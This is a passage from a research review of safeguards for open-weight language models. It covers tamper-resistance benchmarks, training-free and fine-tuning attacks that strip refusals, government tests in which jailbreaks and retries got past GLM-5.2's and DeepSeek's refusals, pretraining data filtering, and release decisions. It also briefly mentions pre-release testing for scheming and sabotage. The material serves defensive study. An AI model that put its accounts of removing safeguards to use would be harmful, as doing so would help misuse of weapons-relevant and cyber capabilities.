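Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to settle such disputes in *TamperBench*, using a common set of attacks and measurements. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had already fitted with defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, searching 40 configurations of each kind for the most damaging one. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning,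 because a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer reason is not much use to a criminal.

All 21 models failed against at least one attack, with worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on the general test, before any attack, from about 0.45 to 0.18. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part came from answers in the wrong format.

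Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four barely changed average harmfulness after attack on the two models where the comparison was clearest. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities and still left them harmful. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Larger models were no safer in the few tests available. After a similar attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, both higher (less safe) than the smaller models in their families. This is limited evidence about today's largest open-weight models, which are many times bigger. The study also focuses on defences that preserve refusals, so it provides little evidence about data filtering.

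*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a smaller project, examines how a defence fails as well as whether it does. Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned eleven models on hazardous material for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Each time, they multiplied a safety score (the share of biosecurity questions the model got wrong) by an ability score (its accuracy on general tests), then added up the results over the whole attack. A model that holds out for 400 steps therefore scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state.

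TAR came last, with 0.145. It had a high safety score over the attack, 0.917, but an ability score of only 0.144. The highest-scoring defended model, which used latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, and a similar undefended Llama model scored 0.316. With 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to mean anything. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, came first. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen synthetic training data may be the reason.

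### Attacks that need no training

Most of these defences are designed to stop attackers who fine-tune the model. Someone who runs a model at home can also manipulate its prompts or internal signals, which is cheaper and requires no training run. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests three models against such attacks, including one with a "self-destructive" safeguard and another with safety measures built into its pre-training. It reports large increases in harmful answers and concludes that safeguards designed against fine-tuning remain brittle.

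Kuo and colleagues give figures for TAR and for SEAM, a later self-destructive safeguard. With SEAM, fine-tuning the model for harm also makes it worse at everything else. This deters fine-tuning but has no effect on an attacker who does none. On one set of harmful requests, training-free attacks raised the success rate against an 8-billion-weight Llama model with SEAM from 2% to 73%. Against the same model with ordinary refusal training, the rate rose from 13% to 85%.

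TAR did better here, with the share of requests answered rising from 5% to 26%. On another set of requests, however, the attacks succeeded against it more than 60% of the time. This scoring favors the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. But a patient attacker could also try them all, and ten well-chosen variants reached 85% of the full success rate on average.

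### What current open models ship with

The safeguards in the experiments above are mostly research prototypes. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines a model that a leading developer released. It describes the Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. The model refused most of the 30 cyber requests in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks that required it to develop a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. On sensitive biological questions, it complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American models in the comparison.

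SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, got a worse result for GLM-5.2. The model refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. SaferAI's and CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 agree fairly well on cyber, since CAISI also saw no refusals when the tasks didn't state a malicious purpose. They differ more on biology, probably because they used different questions.

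In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts overcame the refusals. AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model.

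Comparisons with American models reflect differences in filters as well as refusal training. CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any protections in Z.ai's hosted service. That is still the right comparison for judging what someone who downloads the model can do. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 from which someone had already removed the refusals, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

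None of these tests found evidence that GLM-5.2 has a safeguard designed to resist tampering. Z.ai reported no safeguard results of its own, and The Next Web says the company published no safety framework for the model. This is a little surprising, because Z.ai was one of the two organisations behind the open-weight risk framework by Tse and colleagues.

### The newest defences

Kuo and colleagues responded to their own attacks with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which adds one of the training-free attacks to the safety training. Developers can combine it with TAR or SEAM. ART reduced the success rates of the training-free attacks by 10% to 20%, but many of them still worked.

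The newest approach is gradient-sealed unlearning, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026. They argue that a defence has to limit how quickly a model can learn, as well as what it says when it is released. Their method relies on the fact that many units inside a language model pass on almost no training signal when their input is strongly negative. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy on forbidden material to see which units respond most, then trains the original model so that forbidden material makes the input to those units strongly negative. The aim is for an attacker's training to have little effect on the parts of the model that matter most.

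In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues used this kind of trial run to choose 10% of the units in each layer, then blocked all training updates through them. This reduced what the model gained from forbidden training by about 24%, more than blocking the same number of randomly chosen units did. The result supports the idea that some units matter more than others, but roughly three-quarters of the gain remained.

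Li and colleagues report that the full method resists later fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning does, across several model families and on both WMDP and the invented-author facts. These tests are the developers' own and concern fine-tuning attacks. Because the method works by weakening the training signal, it has no obvious way to stop a training-free attack from drawing out what the model already knows. TAR looked at least as good at the same stage, so this method is better treated as a promising idea than as protection a release can depend on.

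### Whether a higher cost deters casual users

Even a removable safeguard can be useful, because most people who might misuse a model have little skill or patience, and the effort of removing it might deter many of them.

Some evidence supports this view. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned a defence called Booster specifically against it, and the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Such a weak attack is more like what a careless customer might do than what a criminal would do, so a developer who wants to keep the tutoring firm from accidentally removing its own safeguards has good reason to use such a defence.

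The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because an unskilled user can download one of the thousands of altered text models already public.

Suppose a new defence forced an attacker to fine-tune a model for 10,000 steps. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a run of this length on a relatively small model cost about $200. That is a thousand times what Qi and colleagues paid in 2023, but if one person pays it and a thousand people download the result, the cost is 20 cents per download.

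Higher removal costs could still delay the first altered copy of a new model, although a $200 job probably takes days at most. They could also matter more for very large models, where each training step costs more. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that it is unclear how the number of steps needed changes with model size, and its author knew of no rigorous studies. A casual user still has to find an altered copy that works and is safe to run, so deterring casual users depends partly on what hosting sites allow.

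### How to read a claim of tamper resistance

The first thing to check is which kinds of attack a test included, because even a large number of attacks can be similar to one another. The 28 attacks used to test TAR were all fine-tuning with different data and settings, and the two that used a different form of fine-tuning succeeded. If a defence has been tested only against fine-tuning, its protection against training-free attacks is unknown, and after the results of 2026 it is reasonable to assume that it is low.

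A training budget given in steps, such as five thousand steps, is also easy to misread, because the computation in each step depends on the size of the model and of each batch of examples. A claim is more informative if it gives the money or computing time the attack required. It should also include the number of times the testers repeated each attack and the worst result. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people test them.

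Qi and colleagues suggest safe ratings as an example of how to describe safeguards honestly. In the United States, a safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't mean the safe is burglar-proof, but a buyer can compare the test with the burglars they expect. A comparable claim about a language model would include the attacks tested and the attacker's budget. It would also include the loss of ordinary ability, since a model that answers every question with nonsense would pass most safety tests.

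Independent testing has changed the conclusions more than anything else. Outsiders could retest RepNoise and TAR because the developers published the protected models. Publishing a model with dangerous abilities before outsiders have tested it is risky, because the weights are already public by the time anyone discovers that a safeguard fails. Before releasing such a model, the developer needs to give independent testers the weights, enough computing power, and time for several attempts.

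## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Data filtering seems the technical barrier most likely to hold after a model's weights are copied, because a model that never learned the hazardous material leaves an attacker nothing to recover. In the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judge it to be currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model. Their judgment is not fully independent of the research, because Stephen Casper, one of the lead writers, also co-led the main public experiment on filtering.

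### From a word list to a new model

A training collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. It screens most documents using very little compute and analyzes the rest more closely.

The first screen is a word search, which takes little compute. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched the whole collection for them. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports about 6,000 terms and a collection of over 400 million documents. More than 90% of documents passed this screen and needed no further check. A word search can't tell a laboratory protocol from a news story about an outbreak, so the rest go to a classifier,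 a small language model trained to sort text. It estimates how likely each document is to be hazardous, and the pipeline drops those above a chosen threshold.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model did, so filtering adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. A developer whose model is already finished would have to train it again from scratch to apply the filter. Fixing a mistake in the filter also means retraining, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that a filter was ineffective until the end of a long training run.

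### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. The models had the same design and were each trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), but the data differed. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the team removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage that emphasises high-quality text. A third had the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage the team kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%.

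Much of what these filters remove is harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the Deep Ignorance classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but found them too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. So the team discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version they did better than guessing but well below the unfiltered model. They showed no apparent loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

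The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on hazardous biology papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, which is training that scrambles a finished model's internal signals on harmful text. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models any hazardous knowledge. The 10,000 steps are the approximate length of the attack, not a measured point at which the filtered models failed.

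This protection costs little to undo. The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think getting the data would be harder. The WMDP paper reports that its questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and these were deliberately kept fairly harmless. Making a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise.

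This argument is convincing for a small group without specialists, but much less so for a government. As with refusals, many people can use one altered copy of a model, so filtering mainly reduces the number of people able to make the first altered copy.

### Later experiments

Other experiments have found the same effect, though its size varies a great deal. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%. An outside summary of the paper gives the raw scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after, so the absolute change was small and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with.

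Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model given about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. The token-filtered models also scored near chance on medical exams while keeping their other knowledge, apart from a slight loss in biology.

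Their fine-tuning results are less encouraging for document filtering, the method in Deep Ignorance. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, the standard unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Shilov and colleagues, using a much smaller model and Wikipedia's biology articles, found a ratio of about 6.5 for a document filter. The studies differ in subject, model size and the point at which they count knowledge as restored, so the "ten times more resistant" figure doesn't apply to filtering in general.

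Filtering may work better when combined with other training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and periodically adjusted the model during training to predict such text badly. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way took over 20 times as much fine-tuning to reach an unfiltered model's level as one trained with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a method that sounds similar, adding documents with false biology, and found no convincing benefit.

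Filtering is also relevant to specialised biology models, because developers usually publish their weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models with up to 3 billion weights worse at modelling those proteins but no worse at modelling others. The effect was again larger in larger models.

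### Knowledge and willingness

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model well behaved, which is different from leaving facts out of its training. They scored web text for harmfulness and filtered it, but they also had a language model rewrite much of the harmful text with explanations of the danger. They added invented conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and tags marking unsafe passages. Attacks on their 1.7-billion-weight model succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% without these measures.

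That is a large improvement against someone who only writes prompts. But when O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the project, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no particular facts and can arise from almost any text. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

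Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens about a subject from the training data helped models recognise the questions they should refuse, though a developer might worry that ignorance of the subject would prevent this. After refusal training, these models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Models trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

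### Knowledge that arrives later

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

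O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool could find the same documents without a model, which limits how much help the model gives. That is reasonable when the answer is a single fact in one abstract, but less reassuring when a capable model can search for hours, read many papers and combine what it finds.

Search may also help explain the most discouraging result from a released model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI says in the model card, quoted by Fortune (2025), that it filtered harmful content from the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Casper and colleagues nevertheless list gpt-oss as a case in which filtering was ineffective. They cite *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, in which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained the model for harm and gave it web browsing for the biology tasks. A model that can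 browse can look up some of what a filter removed. The filter may also have been weak, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI has not published precise details of what it removed or how much.

### Does the danger rest on particular documents?

Filtering training data will not help for long if dangerous ability is just general intelligence applied to a harmful purpose. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the developer of the open-weight Inkling models, proposes that biology is different. It argues that much of the relevant knowledge consists of experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, that a model learns from particular documents instead of deducing. If so, a developer could withhold these findings without affecting ordinary use.

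Thinking Machines also describes two ways the hypothesis could be wrong. A model with strong general reasoning might infer the missing findings, or the boundary between dangerous and ordinary knowledge might be too blurred for any filter to separate them.

To test the first possibility, researchers could train a highly capable model without the documents, give it plenty of time to reason but no search tool, and have specialists compare its protocols with those of an otherwise identical model trained with the documents. If the gap in quality closed as models became more capable, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. In experiments so far, the gap has instead widened with model size. But those experiments used models with at most a few billion weights, and most tested how well a model predicts text, which is a poor measure of its ability to reason at length about an experiment.

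Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in them. A model can therefore learn more from the material a filter misses than the filter's designer expects. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering whole fields of science seems to give durable protection, while filtering niche topics does not. This casts doubt on the hypothesis that the danger rests on a few documents, because removing only those should then be enough. Removing a whole field also removes a lot of useful biology.

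Cyber skill fits the hypothesis badly. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and a model gets that understanding from ordinary code. A filter could remove collections of attack tools and articles about them, but a good programmer can write new tools. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

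### Withholding a part of the model

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people with good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers. A newer idea is to let the model learn the material but confine that knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. The developer keeps the complete model for vetted users and publishes a version without that part.

Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of a model's weights for biology. Training text labelled as biology changed only those weights. For part of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The resulting model took as much fine-tuning to relearn biology as one trained with a strict filter. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

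The main advantage of reserving part of the model for hazardous knowledge is that labelling mistakes do less harm. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model learns from it. With a reserved part, much of what the model learns from the missed document seems to end up there anyway. In a test with two languages, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of the unwanted language unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model retained only as much of that language as it would have learned from ordinary training on fewer than 1 million tokens.

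Those models had at most 254 million weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a model with 5 billion weights and put virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in separate removable modules. Removing a module gave nearly the same result as filtering its subject out of the training data, and one training run replaced five. When only half of the training data was labelled, the modular model kept the subjects out much better than filtering did. However, the team's test of relearning was mild, using only about half a million tokens. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

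*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) works at a larger scale and with models that have already been trained. Many recent models consist partly of "experts", small networks, only a few of which process each token. Jin and colleagues add new experts, train the model to send hazardous material to them, remove them, and then use RMU to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remains. With Qwen3.5-35B (about 35 billion weights), accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, and a general knowledge score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%.

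In the headline result on durability, the biology score rose only to 42.8% after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning with no life-science material. But for that run the developer put the removed experts back, fine-tuned the complete model and removed them again, which members of the public can't do because they don't have the experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced model directly, as a downloader would, the score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly where it stood before the RMU step. The fine-tuning had therefore probably undone the effect of RMU and left only the effect of removing the experts. An attacker trying to restore the knowledge would presumably raise the score further.

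The same method lowered Qwen3.5-35B's cybersecurity score to 28.2%, close to chance, with little loss on general tests. This evidence is limited because the cybersecurity questions test knowledge about security and the general tests included no programming. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used a related technique to remove unwanted behaviour, rather than hazardous knowledge, from models with up to 32 billion weights. The largest model in these studies to have hazardous knowledge separated from the start of training had 5 billion weights.

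A withheld module can also be stolen. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, putting the experts back raised the biology score from 32.4% to 80.8% immediately. A developer who filters the training data has no such file to protect.

### Which harms it suits, and who has to choose it

Filtering works best when a harm depends on precise knowledge that appears in few documents and has few ordinary uses.

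| Harm | How well filtering suits it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Best case | Depends partly on specific findings, though search can supply some of them |
| Chemical weapons | Probably well | Similar reasons, but less separate testing |
| Cyberattacks | Poorly on present evidence | The skill overlaps with ordinary programming and with defence |
| Fraud and impersonation | Hardly at all | Needs only fluent writing or a realistic voice |
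| Abusive text, or willingness to help with crime | Poorly | A tendency, which needs no special facts |
| Sexual images of children | Partly | Developers can remove abusive images, but a model may combine what it learned from lawful ones |

At best, filtering removes only knowledge. It doesn't affect whether an attacker can get materials or has the laboratory skill to use them.

Only the developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of training, and it has to decide to do so before training starts. Hosting sites and governments can't add this barrier to a trained model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) looked for a substitute that developers could apply after a test had revealed a dangerous ability. The substitute had to remove the ability, resist tampering and leave related skills intact, and no method in the study met all these requirements.

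Developers have some reasons not to filter, since it removes useful science, customers in biology may notice the loss, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues propose shared filters, which would at least save each company from building its own. Secrecy makes it hard to know who already filters. Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, told Fortune that the large companies could afford this work but reveal very little about their training data. A buyer or regulator who wants to rely on a filter therefore needs to ask what the developer removed, how much, and what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning with search switched on.

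A developer that filters its training data can't prevent misuse of another developer's model. An attacker will choose the least filtered model that is capable enough. Filtering a new model's training data is most useful when the model is clearly more capable than anything already public, and the benefit lasts until someone publishes an unfiltered model of similar ability.

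## Deciding on release: worst-case tests and the time that delay buys

A developer can't reverse the decision to publish a model's weights, and it doesn't control what happens to the model afterward. Before deciding, it needs to know what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, and whether withholding the weights would keep that ability from such people for long enough to matter.

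The first question calls for worst-case testing, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Remove the safeguards from a copy of the model, since an attacker can do the same cheaply.
2. Train the copy for the harm in question, and give it the tools an attacker would have, such as web search.
3. Compare the result with what people can already get from other models and ordinary sources.
4. Choose a level of access, from no release at all to public weights.

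### What refusals hide from a tester

Many developers have not publicly reported taking the first two steps. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models after removing the safeguards.

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI also measured how much such testing misses. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimated each model's dangerous ability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complies with by its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A model scores low if it refuses everything or if it agrees to everything but knows little. A direct measurement would have required realistic weapons questions with expert answers, which would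 be dangerous to publish.

The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests while their safeguards were in place, and with up to 95% once the safeguards were removed. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on the biology questions, with scores rising from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

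The gap therefore widened as models grew. Nearly all the intact models, whatever their size, scored below 0.05 on the combined measure, so a tester who looked only at these would conclude that the largest was about as safe as the smallest.

The combined score is a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It will overstate the danger if models answer harmful questions less accurately than the harmless ones in WMDP. It also depends on how the safeguards are removed. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while a method without training left it almost unchanged. A tester who uses a method that degrades the model will underestimate the capabilities a more careful attacker would have.

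### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI simulated an attempt to misuse it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training tools.

The researchers first rewarded a copy of the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and general ability stayed about the same. They then trained separately for biological and cyber harms. The biology training gave the model a web browser and used expert question sets and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. The cyber training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a small system to find a hidden piece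 of text.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat.

The maliciously trained gpt-oss beat o3 on one of four biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On further tests run with help from the nonprofit SecureBio, the model matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

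The cyber training achieved very little. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could bring the model to the High level, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not bring the model to that level. OpenAI also found that another open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and it published the weights.

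This was a serious test, with a more capable attacker than most open models are likely to face. It has several weaknesses, some of which make gpt-oss look more dangerous and others less. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also compared it with a version of o3 without refusals, which made gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison, because real attackers using a closed model have to get past refusals, filters and account bans. The training sets were small, and nobody tried to restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might have got further.

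Thinking Machines ran a lighter version of the procedure on its Inkling models. It fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related and cyber tasks. It does not describe training them to become better at those tasks, so this was closer to OpenAI's first stage than to the whole study. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
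- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI covered weapons and cyber.
- Apollo Research looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open models. It also considered whether an existing danger could become easier to exploit because Inkling handles images and sound or is easy to customise, which a capability score might not show. Its conclusion is plausible for models that their own developer places behind the frontier, but *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives no scores to check it against.

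### Marginal risk, and why small increments add up

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a claim about marginal risk should contain. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, and describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions.

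Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this scheme and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added considerably to the risk of sexual images made without consent, but little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. In February 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at such searches with open models. By August 2026, Z.ai was holding back the weights of a model because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Any estimate of marginal risk therefore needs a date, and a developer should repeat the comparison before each release.

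How much risk a release appears to add also depends on the baseline. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. A closed model with similar scores doesn't quite fit that description, because its host can watch for abuse and withdraw access.

The more basic objection is that small increments add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open model increases the number of people able to carry out some attack by 5%. Every developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to the previous one. But after 15 releases the number has roughly doubled, even though no single release seemed worth stopping. Competition makes this worse, since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

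The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this objection, and Wallace and colleagues raised it about their own method. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, so that open models don't reach a dangerous level unnoticed through a series of modest releases. One practical way is to compare each new model with both its latest rivals and a fixed reference, such as the best open model of two years earlier. The fixed reference would make the accumulated risk visible, though it would not settle how much total risk is acceptable.

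Even a good estimate doesn't settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues note that their scheme does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks and covers only harms people have already thought of.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, turns such assessments into a release decision. It sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
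|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and ordinary safety practices |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage access, for example through a hosted service or vetted researchers |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular harm | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

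To assign a model a colour, developers consider where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could move from yellow to green as society's defences improve, because the exposure created by the first three factors would become more tolerable.

This is a sensible way to organise the decision, but it doesn't make the decision much easier. Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Resilience also varies between countries, and people in all of them can download a public model, so a developer that judges resilience by a well-defended country will set the threshold too high for others.

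The yellow zone's main controls are restricted access and monitoring, which stop working once the weights are public. A model that still needs those controls isn't ready for a public download, so for open weights the yellow zone is best understood as a reason to delay release.

### Staged release in practice

Staged release is one way to use the waiting period. Thinking Machines suggests adding a stage of hosted fine-tuning between a public service and open weights. Customers could then adapt a model while the developer keeps the weights, monitors use and can still revoke access. This is riskier than only answering prompts, but less risky than publishing the weights. Thinking Machines does not assume that every model will reach open release, and says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving a model to the next stage.

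In practice, developers have waited very different lengths of time. The figures below come mainly from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of release decisions.

| Model | Time from announcement to full weights |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 264 days |
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss (2024–2025) | Same day |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | 11 days, with a hosted service from the start |
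| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August 2026) | 14 days, with early access for vetted security partners |

GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case of a developer delaying a release for safety. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would have no control over how people changed or used them.

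eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was, to the best of his knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI wrote the release framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not fully independent, but his claim is narrow and easy to believe.

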